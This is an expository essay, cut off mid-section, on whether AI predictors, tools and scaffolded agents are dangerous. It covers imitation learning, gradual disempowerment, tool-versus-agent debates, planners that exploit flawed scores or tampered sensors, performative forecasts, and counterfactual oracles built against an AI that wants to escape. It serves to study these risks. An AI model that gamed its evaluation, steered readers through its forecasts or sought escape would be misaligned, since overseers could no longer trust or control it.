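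Yudkowsky also pointed out that a system able to simulate human planning must contain something that can plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. Suppose part of the system works out which emails would get a batch of computers built. The computers get built only if somebody sends the emails, and the system needed the plan only to predict what a human would write.

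Cohen and Hutter also consider a worry they trace to Hubinger and colleagues, that a hidden planner might imitate people perfectly during training and pursue its own aim later. During training, the planner could do nothing useful except approve the output of the part that does the imitating. They remark that "a rock could do that", and expect further training to gradually remove the planner. They admit that the argument is not conclusive, because it depends partly on how developers design the system.

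These replies are fairly convincing about systems that only imitate, and they have some mathematical support. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) describes an imitator that sometimes asks a human demonstrator what to do, and asks less and less often as it learns. For an event that would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout, the paper proves an upper limit on how likely it is with the imitator acting instead.

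The historical claim is weak because nobody has been able to take over the world, so history doesn't show what people would do with the ability. Plenty of people have tried to conquer their neighbours. Most people with ten million dollars put it in an index fund rather than risk it all for a chance at ten trillion, but one exception with the ability to take over the world would be enough. And if imitators are safe because humans are too weak to take over the world, the argument no longer applies once an imitator has abilities that humans lack.

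One faithful imitation of a competent civil servant is no more dangerous than the civil servant, but a developer could run a million copies. Together they might do something that no human has ever done, even if each copy could pass for human. People form large groups too, but they have to recruit members who disagree, get tired and sometimes talk to journalists, whereas the copies would start with the same aims and knowledge.

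Speed matters in a similar way, because an imitator that did a year of human work in a day would leave everyone else much less time to notice a fraud or pass a law. Restraints that depend on human slowness would fail even if a human might have taken every step the imitator took.

The imitation may also be unfaithful. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all of today's leading language models start as predictors but then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results. Developers try to keep such a model close to the original predictor by penalising it for straying. Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty becomes unreliable for controlling an advanced system when the predictor is an idealised one that weighs every possible explanation of what it has seen. A predictor is least sure what people would do in situations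 that nobody has met before, which is where a restraint would matter most.

Cohen and Hutter do not claim their argument covers these systems. They conclude that the risk from imitators is small, in "stark contrast" to the risk from agents that plan over the long term and train to be as competent as possible. The precedent is therefore some evidence about a pure predictor, but rather little about most AI models people now use.

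### Why corporations have not taken over

Corporations are another precedent. The usual case for AI catastrophe is that AI systems will have goals that differ from what people want, and will be capable enough to achieve those goals anyway. Sceptics have pointed out that large corporations also fit this description. An oil company pursues profit, which is not the same as human welfare, and it can drill in deep water, which no individual can do. Corporations seek power and do harm, yet few people expect one to cause human extinction. If the argument fails for corporations, its supporters need to explain why it would succeed for AI.

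The most plausible answer is that corporations consist of people. Employees want different things from one another and from the shareholders, so a large company pursues any single goal less consistently than its accounts suggest. Employees can also refuse an order, leave, or tell a regulator. A plan to harm everyone on Earth would need help from thousands of people whom it would also harm. A company made of AI copies might have none of these weaknesses, and it could grow without the arguments and misunderstandings that come with hiring.

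This is a good answer, but it changes the original argument. A catastrophe now requires the system to work without people who could object, in addition to having the necessary goals and capability. An AI model that needs a human to approve its plans, buy its equipment and carry its boxes would be more like a corporation than the usual argument assumes.

A corporation is also a large collection of people with search engines. Nobody steers it completely, but shareholders choose the board, customers choose whether to buy, and courts can fine it or break it up. Each of these controls is slow and partial, and some companies have evaded all of them for years. They have worked well enough so far partly because every part of a company includes someone who knows and cares about what happens outside it.

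### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this protection could disappear without any AI system rebelling. It claims that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with what people want for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work and think for them, so they cannot neglect people completely without harming themselves.

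The economy is an example of how the second reason works. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Companies make coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI systems did most of the work more cheaply, wages would no longer connect production with what people want. Strikes would also lose their force, since an employer could replace the strikers.

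States might change in the same way. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to represent its citizens. Some oil-rich states are a rough comparison, since they depend little on taxing wages and give their citizens little say. But Norway has a lot of oil and is very democratic, so the source of a government's money doesn't alone determine how much say its citizens have.

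Each decision to replace people could look sensible. A company that required human approval for every order might lose customers to a competitor that didn't, and that competitor could then spend some of its profits lobbying for looser rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect these pressures to reinforce one another, which would make it harder to use the state to protect people's place in the economy, or to use economic power to protect their influence over the state. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

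The argument is a forecast about incentives, and it could be wrong in several places. People might keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, or by voting for redistribution while their votes still count. Labour's share of American output has stayed close to 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the more complicated ones to people, whereas AI could take over those as well. The argument depends mainly on whether AI will do so cheaply enough, and in nearly every job.

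Search engines have removed some human contact, for example when someone looks up a poison instead of asking a pharmacist. But they still need a person to type the query, judge the results and act on them, for instance by repairing a boiler. Nearly all the restraints on a person and a search engine working together work by affecting the person.

### Whether the pair is hard to steer

How hard it is to steer a person with a search engine depends on who is trying and what they know. An employer can usually tell an employee what to work on, correct the work after a week and end the job after a month. A stranger can seldom do the same, since people choose most of their own goals, but can often stop a person who is doing harm with the help of the police or a court. So most people with search engines are not hard to steer once someone else finds out what they are doing.

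A person with a search engine is hard to steer while they keep their plans secret. Nobody can correct a poisoner whose plan exists only in their head and their search history, and the first sign of it may be the poisoning. A search engine makes this worse by helping people get further without asking anyone. If the police knew about the plan, they could stop the same person in an afternoon.

A dictator with a search engine is hard to steer because the people who would normally arrest a criminal take the dictator's orders. The search engine adds very little to the dictator's power, which comes mostly from obedient soldiers and officials, any of whom could in principle refuse.

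## How a person and a predictor together become a planner

A search engine leaves every decision to the person who uses it. Some people hope that far more capable AI could work the same way, by showing its results to a person who then decides what to do with them. They call such a system a tool AI, and their best-known example is Google Maps.

### Google Maps and the planning oracle

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. One of his complaints was that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps, he wrote, works out a route and displays it for the user to follow or ignore, and does not act to maximise anything.

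Karnofsky also sketched a far more general version in a few lines of code, which Yudkowsky (2012) quotes in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. The program would:

1. work out what the user wants, and turn that into a way of scoring outcomes;
2. go through all possible actions and predict the outcome of each one;
3. score the predicted outcomes and keep the best action;
4. report that action to the user, with predictions of what would happen at different times and under different conditions.

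An agent could run the same program up to the last step, where it would carry out the action instead of reporting it.

Yudkowsky objects that the sketch leaves the four hardest parts unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding a good plan without trying every action, and explaining the plan. Even Google Maps can't check every route. A designer would probably start with a method such as A* search, which uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to choose which roads to explore first. Some faster versions guarantee only that the route is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest one. For a question like how to cure a disease, nobody could promise even that. The user would get a plan that depended partly on the scoring and partly on which plans the program could easily generate.

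So an oracle that answers with plans has to search through consequences, even if no one carries out the plan. It would also have to be very capable to improve on what people can already do. No one can work out in their head how to solve every scrambled Rubik's cube within 20 moves, and researchers needed decades of mathematics and programming to find a method that could. Yudkowsky argues that an oracle able to beat results like this would need to do original research and write its own programs.

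Reporting the plan is hard too. If somebody asks why Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence that will supposedly produce a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein folds into the right shape. They can still refuse to make it, but they would have to decide based on their trust in the oracle because they couldn't judge the plan itself.

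The obvious remedy, asking for plans that people can understand, would have the oracle choose explanations for their effect on the reader. This raises problems such as forecasts that come true because somebody believes them. Yudkowsky says that telling an AI only to make suggestions is "just more English" until somebody turns that instruction into mathematics.

None of this shows that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent. Yudkowsky says he has made little progress on working out how much people gain when a plan has to go through a human. The gain surely varies a lot, since a driver can see the lake her map is sending her into, but a chemist working with an unfamiliar protein has no such warning.

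### Why tools tend to become agents

Karnofsky expected developers to build tools anyway, because most software makes suggestions and leaves the decision to people. Yudkowsky answered that people mainly notice the software they interact with. Computers move data around their memory, cars change their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without a person approving each step. Developers usually leave people out when their advice isn't worth the trouble of getting it.

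Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed this argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Agents have a commercial advantage because they don't have to wait for people. They may also become more capable, because an agent can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, while a tool can use only what people give it.

The commercial pressure to remove human approval could be strong, because approval takes up a larger share of the total time as the tool gets faster. Suppose a tool takes 9 minutes to plan a job and a person takes 1 minute to approve the plan. If a new version plans 100 times faster, planning takes 5.4 seconds, but the whole job still takes over a minute, so it is only about 9 times faster than before. Without the approval, it would be about 111 times faster.

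Some organisations will accept the delay. A hospital might keep the minute a doctor spends checking if it prevents wrong prescriptions, and the law may require it to. The pressure to remove the delay is strongest where mistakes do little harm or where the harm falls on somebody else.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one writer judged that both camps had been fairly wrong, though the writer still expected AI systems to become agents eventually. Single AI systems had turned out useful for far more than the tool camp would have predicted, yet they were "extremely non-agentic". That judgement is now out of date, because language models increasingly carry out tasks with many steps in software and in the physical world, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents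 Safer*. Developers often make this possible by wrapping a model in a scaffold, ordinary program code that calls the model, passes it information and acts on its outputs.

### Max H's design

The scaffold in *Steering systems* is only a few lines long. It connects these parts:

- **Actions.** The system starts with whatever a program can do in a web browser.
- **World model.** Given a situation and an action, it predicts the next situation and the actions that will then be available.
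- **Evaluation function.** It gives each situation a score. It could be a neural network that has learned from people's ratings, a formula, or a person who reads a description and gives a number.
- **Pruning heuristic.** It picks the few actions worth exploring and decides whether to carry each one out or only predict its result.

The code runs these parts in a loop. It scores the current situation and stops if the score is above a target. Otherwise it uses the pruning heuristic to pick promising actions, uses the world model to predict the result of each, and repeats the process from every new situation. This builds a tree of possible futures, much like the tree of moves in a chess program.

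Suppose the boiler repairer wants 20 more customers by winter. The pruning heuristic might suggest ten ideas, including leaflets, cheap servicing and a deal with a letting agency. The world model predicts where each would lead and what she could do next. The evaluation function counts the new customers in each predicted future, and the loop continues from the futures with the most.

A person could fill any of these slots. With only a search engine, the repairer fills nearly all of them, because she thinks of the options and imagines the results herself. With a predictor, she can ask, "If I offer letting agencies 10% off, how many new customers will I have by December?" If she asks this about ten ideas and then follows up on the best two, she is running Max H's loop by hand, even though the predictor only outputs numbers.

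| Job | Person with a search engine | Person with a predictor | Fully automated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting options | Person, with ideas from web pages | Person | Language model |
| Predicting results | Person | Predictor | Predictor |
| Scoring the results | Person | Person | Function learned from people's ratings |
| Running the loop | Person | Person | A few lines of code |
| Carrying out the plan | Person | Person | Program with a web browser |

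Max H emphasises that no part of the system needs goals of its own. This is easy to accept for the world model, which only predicts, and for the evaluation function, which only gives scores. It is harder to accept for the pruning heuristic, which does most of the planning. Max H compares the heuristic to a person asked for ten plans and the first step of each, but reliably finding actions that lead to a high score is much of what people mean by pursuing a goal. The complete system is still an agent however we describe its parts, because it chooses actions for their expected effects.

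A better predictor helps such a system a great deal, because the system can't undo its actions in the real world. Stockfish can try a line of play in memory and abandon it, but the repairer can't unsend an email, or sign exclusive deals with two rival letting agencies to see which works out better. Without a good world model, the system has to act to learn what its actions do, whereas a perfect model would let it work out the whole plan before doing anything. If it also had unlimited time, it could explore every branch, so even a very poor pruning heuristic would do.

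Max H worries that a small upgrade could therefore make the system suddenly much more capable. Somebody might plug in a better world model or let the program run for longer, without changing the other parts. Training GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers, but one developer can write the code that joins several calls to it. Testing the parts separately would not show what the whole system can do, just as testing a search engine alone would not show what a poisoner could do with it.

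The design assumes that every part is at least as good and as fast as a person at its own task. Max H acknowledged that the agents people were building from language models in 2023 were still far below human level in most respects. How dangerous better agents would be depends partly on how far beyond human ability a plan must be to cause a catastrophe. Max H's intuition is that a plan only slightly beyond it could be enough, while others think it would take far more. The design doesn't settle this disagreement.

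### New plans instead of old documents

A search engine does much of the selecting before its user chooses a page, but it selects from documents that people wrote. Somebody had a reason to write each one, and for a common problem like a broken boiler, other people have probably tried the advice. A planner can return a sequence of steps that nobody has written down or tried. It chooses those steps because it predicts they will score well.

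Bad advice on a web page usually comes from an author who was careless, mistaken or dishonest. A planner can produce bad advice without any of these faults, because a plan that exploits a mistake in the evaluation function gets a high score. Site owners who hid popular search words on their pages exploited mistakes in a ranking in much the same way, but they had to think of the trick, whereas a planner could find one by trying enough combinations.

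For example, imagine a planner that considers four-step plans with ten options at each step, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 plans. The repairer wants satisfied customers, so the planner scores each plan by her predicted online rating in six months' time. Some plans would raise the rating by improving her work. Others would raise it by persuading unhappy customers to complain by phone instead of online. Suppose that 0.1% of the plans score well only because they fool the evaluation function, and that 0.01% score well because they truly succeed:

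- false successes: 10,000 × 0.1% = 10
- true successes: 10,000 × 0.01% = 1

So if the repairer picks one of the 11 top-scoring plans at random, she has a 91% chance of picking one of the 10 that are false.

Now suppose she writes ten plans by hand. If they were random picks from the 10,000, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of them was among those 11. She would almost certainly end up with ten unimpressive plans and know it. Her plans would surely be better than random, since she knows her trade. She might also never think of most of the ways to fool a rating, whereas the planner tries those too.

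Searching more widely does not change the proportion of false plans among the top scorers, as long as the percentages of plans that truly succeed and that only appear to succeed stay the same. But it makes the user much more likely to find a plan of either kind. A harder goal raises the proportion of false plans if it is no harder to fake. If 0.1% of plans only appear to succeed and 0.001% truly succeed, there are 100 false successes for every true one.

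These percentages are invented, and a better evaluation function would reverse the result. If only 0.001% of plans could fool it and the success rate stayed the same, there would be ten true successes for every false one. The repairer can also read the plans. A check that catches nine out of ten false plans and passes every true one would leave her with one of each. But a colleague who judges the plans by the same predicted rating would catch none, because a check has to look at something the evaluation function doesn't measure. A four-step plan for a boiler business is easy enough to read, but a plan that has 4,000 steps or depends on an unfamiliar protein is hard to read.

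### When the camera is the target

The repairer's planner went wrong because an online rating is a poor measure of satisfaction. A related problem can occur even if every prediction is accurate. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper by Hubinger and others, treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" will record. A camera is any channel through which information about the world enters the model's data, including news articles and websites.

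A homeowner who is away for the winter might point a camera at her boiler's pressure gauge and ask a predictor to describe a future in which the camera shows a healthy 1.5 bar. In one future, an engineer has fixed a leak. In another, the needle has stuck. In a third, somebody has taped a photograph of a healthy gauge in front of the lens. All three match her request, because she specified only what the camera would show.

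Making the predictor more accurate doesn't help, since it can predict the picture correctly in every case. Adding a second camera makes tampering harder, but a planner that searches for futures in which both cameras show the right thing may find one where somebody has tampered with both. With a search engine, the homeowner would probably read about leaks and ring an engineer. She could be deceived too, but nothing would have selected the deception for producing the right picture.

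She wants to ask whether the pressure is 1.5 bar, but it is difficult to build a predictor that distinguishes this question from the question of what the camera will show.

### A predictor with no stake in the result

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given everything in a fixed set of data. The training data would keep facts apart from claims. A verified measurement would count as a fact, but a website's statement would be recorded as "this website claimed X on this date", and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether X is true. In the homeowner's case, the actual pressure would be one possible explanation of the picture, and a photograph in front of the lens would be another.

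The proposal also tries to prevent the predictor from developing goals. Its training must be consequence-invariant, meaning it gives the predictor no reason to prefer one effect of its answers over another. Developers may reward the predictor for predicting that a price will rise, if the data support that, but never because publishing the prediction made the price rise. They also may not choose between two saved versions based on which did better after release. If they later observe what an answer led to, they can add this to the data for a future predictor, like any other record.

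The mathematical version uses symmetry. Take any way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and the initial probabilities unchanged. If the swap turns question x into σx and answer y into σy, then a consequence-invariant predictor Q satisfies

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the published prediction affects which way it goes. A predictor steering the counter towards +10 would have to favour "right" whenever the counter was at zero. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't favour either side at zero. The paper notes that this symmetry doesn't rule out a predictor that always pulls the counter back towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. An imperfect predictor will also make some lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry of the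 training process rather than of every predictor it produces.

They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar overall error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

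The proof is simple if we accept that C and R are small, but nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If it had a 1% chance of wrongly approving each harmful reply, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of approving all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the mistakes could easily be related. For example, a predictor that wrongly rated flattery as harmless might approve thousands of harmful replies for that reason.

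### Putting the agency in the scaffold

A predictor that only answers questions would still need help to run an experiment or search a database. Bengio and colleagues would let the surrounding system do these things, but would place the agency in scaffold code that people can audit, or in human processes outside the software. They allow the use of tools under several conditions:

- A tool may be used only to make the answer to the current question more accurate.
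- Its results may enter the predictor only as information, and new documents must first go through the process that separates facts from claims.
- Training must not teach the predictor to influence the world through its use of tools.
- If a learned component chooses which tools to use, it must count success as better prediction, not as some effect on the world.

Under these conditions, the repairer's system could look up gas prices before predicting demand for new boilers. Its developers could not train the predictor on how much money she made by following its advice.

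The scaffold would also contain a guardrail, which uses the predictor to compare the risk of harm if the system answers with the risk if it doesn't. The comparison uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If releasing an answer would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer. But if 50 answers each raised the odds of harm by 5%, and the effects multiplied, every answer would pass and the odds would still rise more than elevenfold. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers would have to check the risk from the whole series separately.

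This proposal improves on Max H's design mostly by making the world model safer. That matters because a world model with hidden aims could corrupt every plan. But Max H's point was that a system can be dangerous even if none of its parts has aims, and the new proof doesn't cover the complete system. Bengio and colleagues say that a system containing their predictor may be an agent, and they leave the safety of such systems to other work. They also don't address deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or interactions between several predictors. People would still have to specify which outcomes count as harm. The paper sets out requirements for separating facts from claims, but not a finished method.

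The predictor's honest mistakes matter more once somebody uses it for planning. Suppose the repairer's planner stops using online ratings and instead uses the predictor to estimate how likely each plan is to leave her customers satisfied. An ideal predictor would solve her problem by giving the ten false plans low probabilities, but a real one would only approximate the ideal. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be overconfident less and less often on the questions it is given in use, but they don't rule out rare exceptions. A planner that scores 10,000 plans this way and keeps those with the highest probabilities is quite likely to find the exceptions, even though nobody designed it to look for them.

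The proposal therefore seems most convincing when a person asks a few questions about plans they already had. It is less reassuring when the predictor's answers determine which of thousands of new plans the person sees.

### Whether better predictions lead to better decisions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, is more hopeful about AI systems that stay narrow, because he thinks they can improve people's ability to direct events. On this view, a model that forecasts demand or predicts how a protein will fold helps people choose better, but they still make the choice themselves. The repairer's first ten questions to her predictor fit this description well.

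One objection is that separate tools can be combined. A narrow forecaster would supply the world model that Max H's design needs, and somebody else could write the loop. Another is that better forecasts also help people with bad aims, and lose some of their benefit when rivals have them too. These objections seem weaker for tools that check plans than for tools that propose them. A program that looks for side effects in the repairer's own plan gives her another chance to notice a mistake without adding 10,000 new plans for her to worry about.

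Ngo's view also requires that whoever receives a prediction uses it well. Zhao and colleagues tested this with AI agents in place of people. Four language models carried out office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks with no predictions, with risk predictions as advice, or with a guardrail that sent risky actions back for revision. In the main comparison, each model made its own predictions.

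When the predictions were given as advice, two of the four models followed safety rules more closely on the computer tasks and the other two followed them less closely. The stricter guardrail improved all four models on those tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. On the household tasks, it raised the rate of confirmed safe success for only one model, from 20% to 33%, and lowered it slightly or substantially for the other three. The guardrail also used about six times as much text per computer task as working without predictions, and about three times as much per household task.

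Some of the safety gains persisted even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions. Perhaps the agents benefited from having to reconsider an action, regardless of the prediction, much as human forecasters did better with an assistant designed to give bad advice. The predictors were ordinary language models, so the test provides little evidence about the disinterested predictor, which nobody has yet shown to work at this scale. Even predictions that the researchers had checked did not prevent later safety violations, because an agent could take a safe step and then do something dangerous a few steps afterwards.

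## How a predictor can steer the person who reads it

A predictor only gives answers, so it can affect the world only through whoever reads them. It can still change what people do in three ways. A forecast can alter the event it predicts, an explanation can persuade someone of something false, and a reader who relies on the predictor may stop catching its mistakes. A predictor could do all of this without any aims, and a search engine already does some of it.

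### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a respected predictor publishes the chance that a certain bank will fail this year. If the published figure is below 50%, savers stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If the figure is 50% or more, savers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%.

Two forecasts would turn out to be accurate. If the predictor publishes 10%, the chance is 10%, and if it publishes 95%, the chance is 95%. But they don't score equally well. A common way to score a forecast is to take the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, and to square it. The expected squared errors are:

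- forecast of 10%: 0.10 × (1 − 0.10)² + 0.90 × (0 − 0.10)² = 0.09
- forecast of 95%: 0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0475

A lower score is better, so a predictor that could choose between the two forecasts to improve its score would announce the forecast of failure, because a bank that will almost certainly fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. If it did this for 100 such banks, about 95 would fail instead of 10, and the predictor's record would look better.

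Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a lender expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. The prediction has this effect even if it is never published, because the lender acts on it.

They define two standards for a predictor whose answers change the world. A predictor is *performatively stable* if it is the best predictor for the world that results from using it. Developers who retrained it on new data would just get the same predictor back. A predictor is *performatively optimal* if no other predictor would have a lower error once we count the effect that each would have on the world. The error in this second standard is the "performative risk":

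performative risk of a predictor = its expected error in the world that results from using it

In the bank example, 10% and 95% are both stable, but only 95% is optimal.

When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected error can be inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose heads has a 70% chance when the forecast is 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75% is then exactly right, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% raises the chance of heads only to 76.7%, so it is almost 7 points too high. But its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because it makes the coin more predictable.

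Developers usually deal with a changing world by repeatedly collecting new data, retraining the predictor on it and releasing the new version. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a stable predictor under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the predictor has only a limited effect on the world. Under similar conditions, the stable predictors are also close to the optimal ones. The bank example breaks the condition on small changes, since moving the forecast from 49% to 51% raises the chance of failure by 85 percentage points. The final forecast then depends on the first one. If the first forecast is 30%, 10% of such banks fail and the next forecast is 10%. If the first is 60%, 95% of them fail and the next is 95%. In both cases, later data will match the new forecast, so further retraining won't change it.

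A stable predictor can be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the predictor with the highest performative risk. In the bank example, however, savers would prefer the stable forecast with the larger error. Neither stability nor performative risk reflects whether people want the world that a forecast helps to produce, so somebody has to consider that separately.

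### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also make itself false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, covers both this effect and self-fulfilling forecasts. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, points out that an iceberg does not react when a ship's captain warns about it, and that the market rarely reacts to one investment manager. But many investors react to a famous forecaster with a good record, and more so if the forecaster has bet their own money on the prediction.

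Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose published chance of failure is 50% or more. A rescued bank has a 5% chance of failing, and an unrescued one has a 60% chance. No published forecast can be accurate, because publishing 60% triggers a rescue, which lowers the chance to 5%, and publishing 5% prevents one, which leaves it at 60%. A predictor scored on squared error does best by publishing exactly 50%, which gives an error of 0.25 whether or not the bank fails. Publishing 49.9% gives an expected error of 0.2502 and no rescue. The two forecasts differ by only 0.0002 in expected error, but the bank's chance of failing is 5% after the first and 60% after the second.

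Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish "learning" from "steering", in which the predictor changes what people do. Finding out that 10% is the right figure when savers are calm would be learning, while causing a panic because panics are easier to predict would be steering. They also describe performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. A student's private forecast about the bank has almost none, but a forecast that appears on every saver's phone might have a great deal.

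### An oracle that is scored only when nobody reads it

Writers on AI risk worry that a very capable oracle would deliberately use its predictions to steer people. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable, and that this could be very dangerous even if its forecasts never become self-fulfilling. One of the paper's examples is a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market.

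Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the incentive. They assume the worst, namely that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could write at least one answer that would persuade people to release it. Their "counterfactual oracle" works like this:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer from everyone, which happens only rarely.
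3. If the draw hides the answer, an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
4. If not, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

As a formula, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the score for answer o when the outcome is F. S has to be a "proper scoring rule", meaning that an oracle whose answer cannot affect the outcome gets its best expected score by reporting what it really expects. Squared error, with a minus sign so that higher is better, is such a rule.

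The oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this by diagramming two versions of the world, the real one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second, so the oracle has no incentive to change the real world.

If savers stay calm when they see no forecast, a counterfactual oracle would put the bank's chance of failure at 10%, and publishing that forecast would keep them calm. In the case of the regulator who rescues banks, it would put the chance at 60%. The regulator would then step in, and the forecast would turn out wrong. A regulator would want such a forecast, because a useful warning describes what will happen if nobody acts on it.

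Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company's profit was a fixed number if nobody saw the prediction. If investors and customers saw it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, a counterfactual oracle should predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the public ones. A public prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but nothing in the network's training favoured it.

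The protection makes training harder, because the oracle learns only from the hidden answers. If the draw hides one answer in 100, the developers need about 10,000 questions to get 100 scored answers. They also have to be able to check each hidden answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work and the draw hides the answer, somebody must test the treatment. And they must not ask a second oracle the same question after the draw has hidden the first one's answer, because the first oracle might then be predicting a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

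In 2019, Armstrong's post *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles like this. The replies include a proposal to have the oracle predict a message from the future. People would promise that, if the oracle's answer stays hidden, they will spend a week finding out what happens and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The replies also include the objection that a hostile AI might appear during that week and write the message itself, which an accurate oracle would then deliver to the present. As with the photograph in front of the pressure gauge, the prediction can be perfectly accurate about a source that somebody has tampered with.

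Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list. If the list contains only "yes" and "no", the oracle has little room to manipulate them. But this offers no protection in the bank example, because a single "yes, it will fail" from a trusted source would be enough to start the panic. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the worst questions for this design are ones where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

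### What training selects for

Ordinary predictors may not need a counterfactual oracle's protection. In the discussion under *Contest*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to arguments that start from what would earn a high reward and then assume training will produce a system that tries to get it. He wanted people to ask which systems training would select.

The usual process, as he described it, is to gather data and then look for the settings that would have predicted that data best. The data may come from a world full of other AI systems, including an earlier version of the same predictor. But the outcomes are recorded before training compares any two sets of settings, so neither set can change them.

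This makes a large difference to the bank. Suppose an earlier version published 10% for 100 similar banks, and 10 of them failed. Training now compares a candidate that says 10% with one that says 95%:

- candidate that says 10%: average squared error of 0.09
- candidate that says 95%: average squared error of 0.81

The second candidate would have scored 0.0475 if the developers had released it and it had caused a panic. But training scores it only on the banks on record, whose savers were calm, and so rejects it by a wide margin.

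Christiano accepted that repeated training leads to a forecast that confirms itself, and asked why that would be bad. In the bank example, it could be very bad if a panic had already begun, because every later version of the predictor would learn to predict more panics. But nothing in the training would have pushed the predictor towards the panic in the first place. A self-fulfilling forecast that arises by accident is probably easier to deal with than one that training pushes a predictor to bring about. The regulator could publish a calmer figure for a year, and the next version would learn from what happened.

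The two sides are closer than they may seem. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) equates Armstrong's design with a familiar kind of training on randomly chosen answers. Christiano doubted that developers even needed to restrict training to hidden answers.

His reply is persuasive about training on recorded data, but developers can bring back selection for influence in other ways. They could release several versions and keep the one that scored best afterwards, which Bengio and colleagues' consequence-invariant training rules out. They could also reward a model based on how readers react to its answers. Training would then favour answers that please or convince readers, who may not be better informed as a result.

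A trained system might also have aims that its training did not require. Another commenter under *Contest* argued that a system that searches for high-scoring answers might aim for a high score on its current answer alone or on every answer it will ever give, and that training on the current answer's score would not reliably distinguish these aims. The objection also applies to counterfactual oracles, because a system with any aim besides scoring well on its hidden answers could still use its public answers to pursue that aim.

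### Persuasion

A forecast about a bank changes people's behaviour with a single number. A language model can also give arguments for that number. The best evidence on how persuasive AI models' arguments are is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

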